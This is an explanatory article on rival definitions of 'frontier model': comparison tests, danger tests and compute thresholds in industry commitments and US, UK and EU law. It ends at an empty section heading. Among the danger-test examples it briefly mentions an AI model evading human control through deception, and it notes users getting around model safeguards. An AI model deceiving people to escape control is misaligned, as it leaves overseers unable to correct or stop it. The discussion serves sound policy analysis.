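# The Frontier Model Forum's 2023 definition of "frontier model" and its rivals

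## The Forum's definition and others that compare a model with the best available

"Frontier model" is a term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It came into common use in 2023 and now appears in laws, voluntary commitments and the membership rules of industry bodies. A scoping definition determines which models or companies a rule, commitment or membership applies to, and therefore who has duties. As late as November 2026, Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, found no universally accepted definition of the term. Most definitions apply one of three tests. A comparison test compares a model's capabilities with those of other models at the time. A danger test is based on whether a model could have capabilities sufficient to cause severe harm, and a compute threshold is based on whether training used more than a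 stated number of arithmetic operations.

Definitions of the frontier usually start from a broader class of models. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks, like the large language models behind chatbots. A narrow model does one task or a small set of tasks, such as predicting protein structures. Many writers treat "general-purpose AI" and "foundation model" as synonyms, though Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that "general-purpose" emphasizes the range of tasks, while "foundation" emphasizes the model's place in a supply chain, where others build on it. "Frontier" adds a ranking, so a general-purpose model far behind the leaders doesn't qualify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats frontier AI as the subset of general-purpose AI at or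 near the state of the art.

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is the industry body that gave the term "frontier model" its best-known early definition. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one representative of each of the six companies on its board. The Forum is a non-profit funded by member fees. It works on safety practices, research and sharing information about severe risks, chiefly biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks.

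### The wording of July 2023

The Forum's founders issued a joint text on 26 July 2023, which Google published as a blog post, *Frontier Model Forum*, and Anthropic (2023) as a press release. Under its definition, a frontier model is a "large-scale" machine-learning model that can do "a wide variety of tasks", and its abilities must "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Each phrase excludes some models, but most are partly open to interpretation.

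The Forum's definition gives no number or unit for "large-scale". The term might refer to the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), the volume of training data or the amount of computation. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) lists all three, along with expected capabilities, as quantities that could be used to define the frontier. Read strictly, "large-scale" would exclude a small model that outperformed every larger one, which would be an odd result for a body concerned with capability.

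"Exceed" is a strict comparison, so a model that only ties with the best existing models does not qualify. The definition has no minimum margin, so a lead of a tenth of a point would be enough.

The phrase "currently present in the most advanced existing models" sets a threshold that rises whenever a more capable model appears. But "existing" is ambiguous. It could mean released models only, or all models that have finished training. A model that only its developer's staff can use exists in the ordinary sense of the word. If such models count, only a model still in training or being planned could exceed the existing ones.

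The phrase "a wide variety of tasks" excludes narrow models, even those far ahead of their rivals, but the definition again doesn't specify how many tasks are enough.

From the start, the definition was part of the Forum's membership criteria. The Forum was open to organisations that "develop and deploy frontier models (as defined by the Forum)", showed a strong commitment to the safety of such models, and were willing to contribute to joint work. If the definition is read literally, a company could develop a frontier model, but deploying it would end that status. A model that outperforms everything on the market exceeds the existing models while it stays in-house. Once released, it becomes one of them, and no model can exceed itself. On this reading, the founders themselves could not have qualified on the basis of any product already on sale.

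Probably nobody meant that. One more charitable reading is that the sentence describes the next generation of models. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023), a news item from the following week, reported that the companies spoke of models "which are being developed and will exceed existing model capabilities". This reading suits a body that hopes to agree on safety practices before the models arrive. "Develop and deploy" then describes a company's line of business, so there is no need to ask which product qualifies on which day.

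Another charitable reading compares a model with those that existed when the developer built it. A model that surpassed them all is a frontier model and remains one after release. This reading fits poorly with the word "currently". It would also need a rule for when the status expires, because otherwise a model that broke records in 2020 would remain a frontier model permanently, even after cheap successors had overtaken it.

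Two months before the Forum's announcement, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) had used a looser comparison. The paper, written by a group that included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, placed at the frontier models that are "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models". A model can easily meet this condition on release, so the definition avoids the problem that release poses for the Forum's. The paper also required the model to differ from others in scale, design or its mix of capabilities and behaviours, because researchers understand novel models less well. A near-copy of a leading system would therefore not qualify, even though it meets the capability condition. Later wordings dropped the novelty requirement.

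### "Match or exceed"

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, a briefing for participants in the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, described frontier AI as "highly capable" general-purpose models that can do many different tasks and whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of "today's most advanced models". The government acknowledged that it was building on definitions already used by companies and civil society. Its description omits the Forum's term "large-scale", but the important change is the addition of "match", which the EU's AI Act also pairs with "exceed". Because the best model on the market matches its own capabilities, it can count as a frontier model under this wording.

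"Today's" is slightly ambiguous. If it means the day on which somebody applies the definition, the bar rises with each new leading model. If it means autumn 2023, the bar is fixed, and any later model that equals the leaders of that time is frontier AI, even if such models have become ordinary. The government said it was working to identify where the frontier "currently is and where it may advance to", which suggests the first reading. In effect, it also admitted that the definition does not locate the frontier by itself and that somebody has to measure where it is.

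The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, named the language models underlying ChatGPT, Claude and Bard (Google's chatbot at the time) as frontier AI in 2023. It left out "powerful narrow AI" such as AlphaGo (which plays Go), AlphaFold (which predicts protein structures) and the image generator DALL·E 3.

The summit's scope was wider than the definition of frontier AI. It covered the frontier of general-purpose AI and, in some cases, specific narrow models with potentially dangerous capabilities. The government explained that nobody could know how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be, and that narrow models might serve as tools for general ones. A comparison test cannot include such models, because they do not compete with the leading general-purpose models. The summit included them because of their potential danger, the criterion that *Frontier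 AI Regulation* (2023) had made central to its definition that July.

At the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government published on 21 May 2024 as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More companies had signed by February 2025. The full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), keeps "match or exceed" but drops "today's", which removes the doubt about the date. It also extends the definition to "models or systems", where a system is a model together with the software around it. Including systems matters because tools such as web browsers, and programs that let a model plan and act in steps, can add a good deal to what the model can do alone.

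More depends on the Seoul definition than on the summit briefing's, because it determines which models the signatories' commitments cover. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model at all. A closing note limits all these promises to frontier models and systems, so on a literal reading, a signatory whose best model falls short of the leaders has promised nothing about it. The first sixteen signatories included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but also Samsung Electronics, IBM, Naver and G42, and it is hard to believe that all sixteen had a model level with the best in May 2024. The commitments make more sense if "match" is interpreted generously, but the text does not define it that way.

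### The Forum's twelve-month rule

The Forum has since replaced its original wording. On its website, it describes "frontier AI" in general as the general-purpose models that make up the state of the art, and it gives a separate definition for membership purposes. Under the membership definition, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months" on "a range of conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments". The Forum made the change between July 2023 and September 2024, when the new text was already online.

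The Forum explains that the rule is deliberately broader than one confined to the current state of the art, so that more organisations able to contribute to its work can take part. A candidate has to beat only the best of the other models that have been on wide release for a year or more, rather than the best model of today. Because the definition includes the word "other", a year-old leader does not have to beat itself. A model that its developer offers only to selected customers is not "widely deployed", so candidates do not have to beat it, however good it is. The Forum does not specify how widely a model must be deployed to count.

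The membership criterion loosened along with the definition. In 2023 a member had to develop and deploy frontier models. When Amazon and Meta joined, on 20 May 2024 according to the Forum's *Updates*, the Forum said that they, like all members, had to show they were "actively building toward or deploying" such models. By 2025 the Forum's *Membership* required evidence of the expertise and resources to "develop or deploy at scale" frontier models. A company can meet that criterion without having a frontier model when it applies, so the exact definition matters less than it did in 2023. The Seoul definition remained in force alongside the Forum's. In August 2024 the Forum reported that every member had signed the Seoul commitments, so the same six firms were using one definition for their commitments and another for membership.

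### Five invented models

An invented example shows how much the wordings differ. Suppose everyone accepts a single benchmark, "existing" means released, and five general-purpose models have the ages and scores below. Model D is ready but unreleased. The last column applies the Forum's present rule again four months later, with nothing else changed.

| Model | Months since release | Score | Forum, July 2023 | UK, 2023 | Forum, present | Forum, present, four months later |
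|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 20 | 50 | out | out | out | out |
| A | 14 | 60 | out | out | in | out |
| B | 8 | 75 | out | in | in | in |
| C | 2 | 74 | out | in only if 74 "matches" 75 | in | out |
| D | unreleased | 85 | in | in | in | in |

Under the 2023 wording, only D qualifies, because only D exceeds B's 75. If each model is instead compared with those on the market when its developer built it, A and B also qualify, since each exceeded all of them, but C does not. Z's status would depend on models older than itself. Under the UK wording, B and D qualify. C is one point short, and the wording doesn't specify whether a one-point gap counts as a failure to match.

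Under the Forum's present rule, a model must beat those that are at least twelve months old, which here are Z and A. B, C and D all score above 60, so they qualify. A has to beat only Z, and it does. Four months later, B turns twelve months old and becomes one of the models to beat. A scores lower than B, so it stops qualifying at 18 months old. C scores one point lower than B and stops qualifying at only six months old, while B, which is twice as old, still qualifies.

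This seemingly perverse result follows directly from the rule. A model, whatever its age, keeps its place until another at least as good has been on wide release for a year. C arrived slightly behind a leader that was already six months old, so it had six months left. If D's developer releases it one month from now and no other model displaces B first, B will keep its place until D is a year old, when B will be 21 months old. More oddly still, two leaders with equal scores, both more than a year old, would both drop out because neither outperforms the other.

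D's release would immediately change which models qualify under the other wordings. Under the 2023 text, no model would qualify any more. Under the UK text, only D would, because B's 75 would no longer match the best. The Forum's present rule would give the same list before and after the release, which has some value for a company that wants to know whether it will still belong next quarter.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues use a rule similar to the Forum's. It covers any general-purpose model or system that is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art", judged by its scores on a wide range of general benchmarks. In the example, A is eight months behind by release dates, because its score of 60 was the best available until B appeared eight months ago. Z is fourteen months behind and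 doesn't qualify. The resulting list is the same as the Forum's. When B turns twelve months old, A and C will be exactly a year behind and will still qualify for that one day. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues consider the inclusion of systems the main difference between their definition and the Forum's.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a time limit leaves very few systems in scope if progress slows and many if it speeds up. In the example, if nobody beat B for years, B would soon be the only frontier model on the market, although several competitors might be nearly as good and just as risky. Brundage and colleagues keep the capability test because capabilities are more directly related to risk than inputs such as money or computing power. They concede that input measures are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

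### Which benchmarks, and what if the lead is split?

There is no single agreed benchmark like the one in the example. The 2023 text, the UK text and the Seoul commitments do not specify how to measure capabilities. The Forum's present rule refers to "a range" of benchmarks without listing them. Shevlane and colleagues noted in May 2023 that even their loose definition would require many judgement calls about which evaluations to include and how to weight them.

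Which of two models outperforms the other can depend on the test. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compares models on SWE, a test of software engineering, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores higher than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, on SWE (79.6 to 77.2) but lower on GPQA (74.1 to 83.4).

Neither model outperforms the other if an assessor requires a lead on every benchmark, and each outperforms the other if a lead on any one benchmark is enough. The assessor could also take a weighted average. If software has weight *w* and science 1 − *w*, Sonnet 4.6 scores higher only when 2.4*w* is greater than 9.3(1 − *w*), which requires a software weight of roughly 80% or more. With equal weights, the older model scores higher, 80.3 to 76.9.

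Averages can also hide differences between models. In the same data, DeepSeek-V2.5 scores 16.8 on software and 66.2 on science, while Claude 3.5 Haiku scores 40.6 and 41.0. Their averages are less than a point apart, so a test based on averages would treat them as nearly equal even though they are good at different things. Margins between the top models are sometimes tiny. Claude Opus 4.6 beats Opus 4.5 by 4.3 points on science but trails it by 0.1 on software. Under a rule that requires a lead in every area, Opus 4.6 would not "exceed" a model that most users would consider weaker. Requiring only a "match" is less strict, provided that somebody states how large a gap still counts as a match.

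On a natural reading, the "or" in the Forum's definition means that a general-purpose model with middling scores on conventional benchmarks would still be a frontier model if it outperformed every year-old model on a high-risk assessment, such as a test of practical virology. Brundage and colleagues would not count it, because their definition uses only general capability benchmarks. They recognise that some systems, because of the data behind them, could be dangerous in one area but unimpressive overall, and suggest that an auditing regime might add separate thresholds for particular kinds of risk.

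*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) goes further and counts models at the frontier of capability in "general-purpose or specialized domains", with no fixed threshold. A protein-structure model that leads its field would then qualify, and somebody would have to choose benchmarks for each specialized field too.

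## Defining frontier models by the harm they could do

Governments that want to regulate the leading models mostly worry about the damage those models might do, which a comparison test does not measure. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors published on 6 July 2023, uses the term "frontier model" for "highly capable foundation models" that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to put public safety at severe risk. Severe harm means significant physical harm or the disruption of key social functions on a global scale, whether through misuse or by accident. The Forum's definition, published twenty days later, does not mention harm.

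### The wording of the danger test

The most important word in the definition is "could", because Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to assess a model's risks before releasing it and, at the frontier, even before training it. A definition limited to models that *do* have dangerous capabilities would defeat that purpose, because developers would not have to test a model until someone already knew it was dangerous.

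The word "could" also reflects how capabilities appear. A language model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes improved suddenly. Other skills appear after release. Users discovered that asking a model to reason step by step improves its answers, and customers can add skills by fine-tuning a model (training it further on their own data) or connecting it to tools.

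Critics had called the sudden jumps in capability a "mirage" created by all-or-nothing scoring, under which a model that gets steadily closer to the right answer scores zero until it gets the answer exactly right. Anderljung and colleagues replied that exact success is often what matters, and that nobody knows beforehand which smoother measure would predict it. If somebody found such a measure, the case for defining frontier models by the harm they "could" do would weaken, since regulators could then forecast which models will be dangerous.

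Taken literally, "could" would cover almost any large model, because almost any might have an undiscovered dangerous skill. The paper's appendix therefore adds that there must be "good reason to believe" that the model could have dangerous capabilities. As a starting point, Anderljung and colleagues suggested that regulators assume the next generation of state-of-the-art foundation models meets this condition. In practice, their test for danger therefore initially depended on how a model compared with others.

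The restriction to foundation models leaves out narrow models, including dangerous ones. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted rules would suit dangerous narrow models better. A developer who builds a model to maximise the toxicity of compounds or the virulence of pathogens intends the harm or can at least foresee it, and so is easier to hold liable. A foundation model still counts as a frontier model if somebody could fine-tune it to be dangerous in a single field.

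This argument is weaker for narrow models with a benign purpose. One of the paper's examples is a drug-discovery system that researchers used to search for the most toxic molecules. It identified more than 40,000 candidates, including some known chemical weapons. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers whose think tanks held workshops on frontier regulation that summer, left open how to treat models such as AlphaFold, which have little in common with a chatbot but could pose serious risks in a more advanced form. The UK summit added some narrow models to its agenda.

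Anderljung and colleagues said it was unclear where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous" and gave four examples instead. A model might enable a non-expert to design and make new biological or chemical weapons. It might produce and spread highly persuasive disinformation, tailored to each recipient, with little instruction from its user. It might offer unprecedented hacking abilities that could cause catastrophic harm. It might also evade human control through deception.

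The examples apply different tests. The weapons example depends on who the user is, so a model that helps only trained virologists would not meet it. The example of evading control depends on how a model tends to behave as well as on its skill. The hacking example uses the word "unprecedented", which reintroduces a comparison with other models. Read strictly, it would cover the first model to reach a given level of hacking skill but not the second, although the second could do just as much damage.

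### What a legal definition would need

Anderljung and colleagues did not consider their wording precise enough for binding rules, and in Appendix A of the paper they explore what wording would be. By the usual standards they list, a good legal definition should cover every case that needs regulation and no others, and be precise enough to settle whether a given case falls under it. It should also be understandable to people without expert knowledge, easy to apply and flexible enough to cope with technical progress. They add their own requirement that a developer should be able to tell in advance, from a model's planned specifications, whether the rules will apply to it, because rules might cover development as well as release.

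In theory, a danger test does well on inclusiveness, because danger is the reason for regulating. It does badly on precision, practicability and ex ante certainty. Developers cannot test a model before it exists, and Anderljung and colleagues knew of no rigorous way to predict whether a planned model would be dangerous, so they expected any definition to be over-inclusive. To protect small and academic developers, they wanted clear exemptions for models with no reasonable chance of being dangerous, perhaps all those trained with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

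Somebody also has to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough. An expert regulator could draw up a list and revise it as technology and society change, which would let the regulator learn. But Anderljung and colleagues thought the list might be too rigid for such a fast-moving field. They also feared "regulatory creep", in which the regulator keeps widening the list until it overburdens developers.

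A legislature could limit creep by setting out the factors the regulator must consider, as US statutes often do. One factor might be the size and probability of "counterfactual" harm, meaning harm that would not happen without the model. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a scale like the one in the UK's National Risk Register, but expected the estimates to be extremely difficult and contentious.

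Another option is to regulate only models likely to outperform the most capable model shown to be safe. If tests show that model A, the most capable so far, has no sufficiently dangerous capabilities, regulators could presume that any model likely to perform worse than A is safe too. Each new model shown to be safe would raise the threshold and shrink the regulated group. Unlike the threshold in the Forum's definitions, this one would stop rising once the leading models became dangerous, and every later model above it would still be regulated.

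Anderljung and colleagues doubted that this would work, because someone has to predict that model B will perform worse than model A. Even if A's developer used more computing power and data, B might have a more efficient algorithm or better data. The regulator would therefore have to treat any difference from A as possibly making B risky, unless it could tell trivial differences from important ones. The information needed for that may be highly sensitive and hard to interpret.

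"Frontier AI Regulation" concluded that none of the options seemed "fully satisfying", but expressed optimism that a precise enough definition was possible. Some of its contributors preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at novel and broad capabilities, because under a danger test nobody knows whether the rules apply until the danger has been assessed.

### A moving frontier or a fixed level of risk

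Fist was one of the paper's 24 authors, and in their later post Toner and Fist described this disagreement as one between two meanings of "frontier AI". The term can refer to models at or beyond the current cutting edge, a group that changes as the field advances, or to any model above a certain level of risk, however old it is. They divided the first meaning into a "thin" frontier, which includes only models with unprecedented capabilities or scale, and a "thicker" one, which also includes some models slightly behind. In these terms, the Forum's 2023 wording describes a thin frontier and its twelve-month rule a thicker one.

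A definition based on a moving frontier can include models that fall below a fixed level of risk and leave out models that exceed it. A model that can guide a non-expert through making a pathogen does not lose that ability when a better model comes out, and the danger may grow as copies spread. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model (the numerical values that make up a trained model), and within a week users had posted them on several websites. If the frontier includes only the few most capable models, a dangerous model could drop out of it just as it becomes widely available.

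Conversely, a model can outperform all earlier models without being able to cause severe harm. According to Anderljung and colleagues, the best models deployed as of July 2023 posed risks but did not yet appear capable of causing severe harm.

The list of models above a fixed level of risk can shrink, because the skill needed to cause a given amount of harm can change. Anderljung and colleagues expected some models to stop qualifying as society improved its defences against them.

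Toner and Fist saw the appeal of a risk-based definition but thought one that moves with the state of the art was more feasible. A fixed level of risk would eventually cover models far behind the state of the art, which does not fit the ordinary meaning of "frontier". More importantly, they considered it too early for licences or compulsory safety measures, because neither best practices nor regulators' expertise had matured. They proposed starting with a registry in which developers would report on their models' training, test results and safety practices.

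A definition that moves with the frontier works well for reporting requirements, because governments know least about the newest models. It works much less well for requirements to keep dangerous models secure, since those models still need security after they fall behind the frontier. Toner and Fist accepted that governments would probably have to manage both kinds of risk, possibly under separate rules.

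### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2023, models capable of severe harm were still a forecast. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not generally release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, largely because of its hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn ordinary user access into complete control. Anthropic warned that if such capabilities spread, the consequences for public safety and national security "could be severe". The company gave about 50 organisations access to the model for defensive work.

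The model closely fits the white paper's hacking example, so it meets the danger test if hacking is on the list of dangers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, under its safety policy, the company judged catastrophic risk to be low in four areas: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) and automated AI research. Hacking was not one of them, and Anthropic noted that the policy did not require it to restrict the model. A regulator using the same list would have had little reason to object to a general release.

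In April 2026, Mythos Preview qualified as a frontier model both by comparison with other models and by the harm it could do. It had the highest scores of any model so far on a variety of coding tasks, so on those tasks it met even the Forum's strict 2023 wording. Anthropic attributed its hacking ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning, which supports choosing the most capable general models to check for danger. The order of events also supports defining frontier models by the harm they "could" do. Early signs during training pointed to strong general capabilities, and Anthropic described the leap in hacking skill as a finding from its testing. A rule for models with proven dangerous capabilities would have applied only after that finding.

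The two tests soon gave different results. In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a successor to Mythos Preview and called it the most capable model it had ever trained. Once that successor counts as an existing model, Mythos Preview no longer matches the best and isn't a frontier model under the UK wording. But it can still break into software, so it remains one under the danger test unless defences have improved enough. They had improved somewhat by early June, when the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Repairing those flaws removes targets, but programmers keep writing software with new ones, so the repairs probably aren't enough to change the result of the danger test.

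The successor came in two forms that use the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, without the relevant safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners. The white paper's definition would treat the two alike because it concerns what a model could do, and the paper describes safeguards as unreliable because users keep finding ways around them. A danger test for whole systems could cover Mythos 5 and exempt Fable 5, if the regulator trusted the safeguards.

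### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and had released its weights by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking skill beforehand. It removed cyber-related data from the training material but kept general coding skills, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0% and a similar version without the cuts scored 90.5%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives further scores of 33.3% for the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, and 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, an open model from Moonshot's rival DeepSeek.

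Whether Kimi K3.1 Pro counts as a frontier model depends on how its general capability is compared with that of other models. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53. Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore fails the Forum's 2023 test. Under the UK wording, it is unclear whether a model three points behind "matches" the leader. The model very probably qualifies under the Forum's twelve-month rule, since it outscored several of 2026's leading models.

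Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This test compares models on a single dangerous skill. The uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's model by 4.8 points. The released version trails DeepSeek's by 4.7 points and, according to Moonshot, is also behind the best closed models.

A danger test depends on whether a model that scores 81% could cause severe harm, which the score alone cannot show. Anyone with the weights can train the model further and might restore some of the missing skill, so there is a good case that it "could" be dangerous enough. The best counterargument is that attackers who can already download DeepSeek's model gain little from a slightly weaker one. That argument does not apply to a comparison with Mythos Preview, because most attackers cannot use Mythos Preview and would gain from a weaker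 model that they can download.

Moonshot's cuts also had a limited effect. Even without the cyber-related data, K3.1 Pro scored more than twice as high as its predecessor on the hacking test. Much of the gain probably came from better general coding, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. A model kept behind its rivals in hacking may therefore still cross a fixed danger threshold as its general capabilities improve.

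## Defining frontier models by training compute

A compute threshold classifies a model by the amount of arithmetic used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications. Developers can estimate this figure before training, when they cannot yet know how the model will rank against rivals on release or whether it will prove dangerous. US state laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU uses 10^25, but only as a presumption that a developer can contest.

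### The case for counting operations

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, the white paper that proposed the danger test, Anderljung and colleagues also made a case for compute thresholds. They suggested that a regulator could treat any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute as potentially dangerous. Such a threshold is simple and objective, and developers can apply it before training because they plan the size of a run carefully for technical and financial reasons. It also spares small developers. By the paper's estimate, 10^26 operations would cost about $100 million or more in computing alone, so a university laboratory would not exceed that amount by accident, and a company that did could probably afford to comply.

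Defining frontier models by training compute assumes that compute is a decent guide to capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, has indirectly tested this. When developers disclose too little about a language model, Epoch estimates its training compute from its benchmark scores. For models whose training compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch estimated that DeepSeek-V2 used 4.6 × 10^24 operations, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24, so the model performed like one trained with more than four times as much compute. Compute is therefore a good guide to which of two models is more capable when one used a hundred times as much as the other, but a poor guide when one used only 50% more.

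### How 10^26 entered state law

Anderljung and colleagues offered 10^26 only as an example and did not argue that danger begins there. In October 2023, three months after their paper, President Biden's executive order on AI used the same number to decide which models developers had to report to the government. No model on the market had crossed that threshold at the time, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 critique from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. The critique finds no strong technical basis for the figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI laws, describes the order's threshold as the reference point for most state bills.

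According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's summary, the state's first attempt, SB 1047, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market rates for cloud computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 further operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing among other things that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

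A year later he signed its successor, SB 53, which kept the 10^26 compute threshold but dropped the cost threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Counting integer operations prevents developers from avoiding the threshold by switching number formats. The total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, so some duties can apply before the model exists.

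SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a basic report when it releases a frontier model, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and refrain from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, disclose summaries of its risk assessments, and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of its models.

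The revenue test is as easy to apply in advance as the compute test, but it measures the company rather than the model. A start-up with billions from investors and almost no revenue could train the world's most capable model and have only the lighter duties.

By October 2026 three states had enacted laws of this kind, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but only California's is in force. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

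New York's act originally used a different definition, which required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. It had separate criteria for models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed amendments on 27 March 2026 to bring the act into line with California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats California's definition, including the rule for adding up later training and the $500 million tier. The main difference for a developer is New York's shorter deadline for reporting an incident,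 which is 72 hours.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same two thresholds. It requires more of large frontier developers than California's law does, because they must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies this requirement as the notable departure from the other two states' laws.

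### The EU's rebuttable presumption

The EU's AI Act does not use the term "frontier model". Its equivalent is a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", a category based on "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51 presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but the developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the classification stands, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. CSIS points out that the European AI Office can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold.

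A model trained with more than 10^26 operations counts as a frontier model in California, even if it turns out to be mediocre. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, but crossing it only shifts the burden of proof to the developer. Epoch estimates that training the original GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so a model of that size and quality would still trigger the EU's presumption, though its developer could now easily show that it lags behind the leaders. This flexibility means that somebody has to compare models' capabilities, which brings back the disputes about benchmarks that a compute threshold was supposed to avoid.

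### Federal bills

Congress has not enacted a definition. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act for comment before formally introducing it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft uses the 10^26 threshold, according to the Center for Data Innovation. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it adds a revenue threshold even for ordinary "frontier developers", whom the state laws cover regardless of revenue. A company with a very large model but small sales could therefore fall outside the rules altogether. The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

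On 23 July the same two members and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. It grew out of the draft and sets tiered duties based on the developer's size, according to the office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The House referred it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of 9 September.

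### A worked example

A common approximation for the arithmetic in training a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the parameter.

Training an illustrative model with 500 billion parameters (5 × 10^11) on 30 trillion tokens of text (3 × 10^13) would take 6 × 5 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations. That is nine times the EU's threshold and 10% below California's.

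The developer then uses reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning. If this stage takes 15% as much computing as the original run, it adds 1.35 × 10^25 operations, bringing the total to 1.035 × 10^26 and making the model a frontier model in California. If the stage took only 10%, the total would be 9.9 × 10^25, below the state's threshold. A developer this close to the threshold therefore has to plan for the computing used in later training as well as in the first run, because a few more weeks of reinforcement learning can bring new legal duties.

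The developer can do this calculation exactly, but outsiders usually can't because they rarely know the number of parameters or tokens. With an error factor of 2.2, an outside estimate for this model could range from about 5 × 10^25 to 2.3 × 10^26. Among real models, Epoch's 2025 list puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but labels the figure speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which straddles the California threshold.

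### How many models cross the lines

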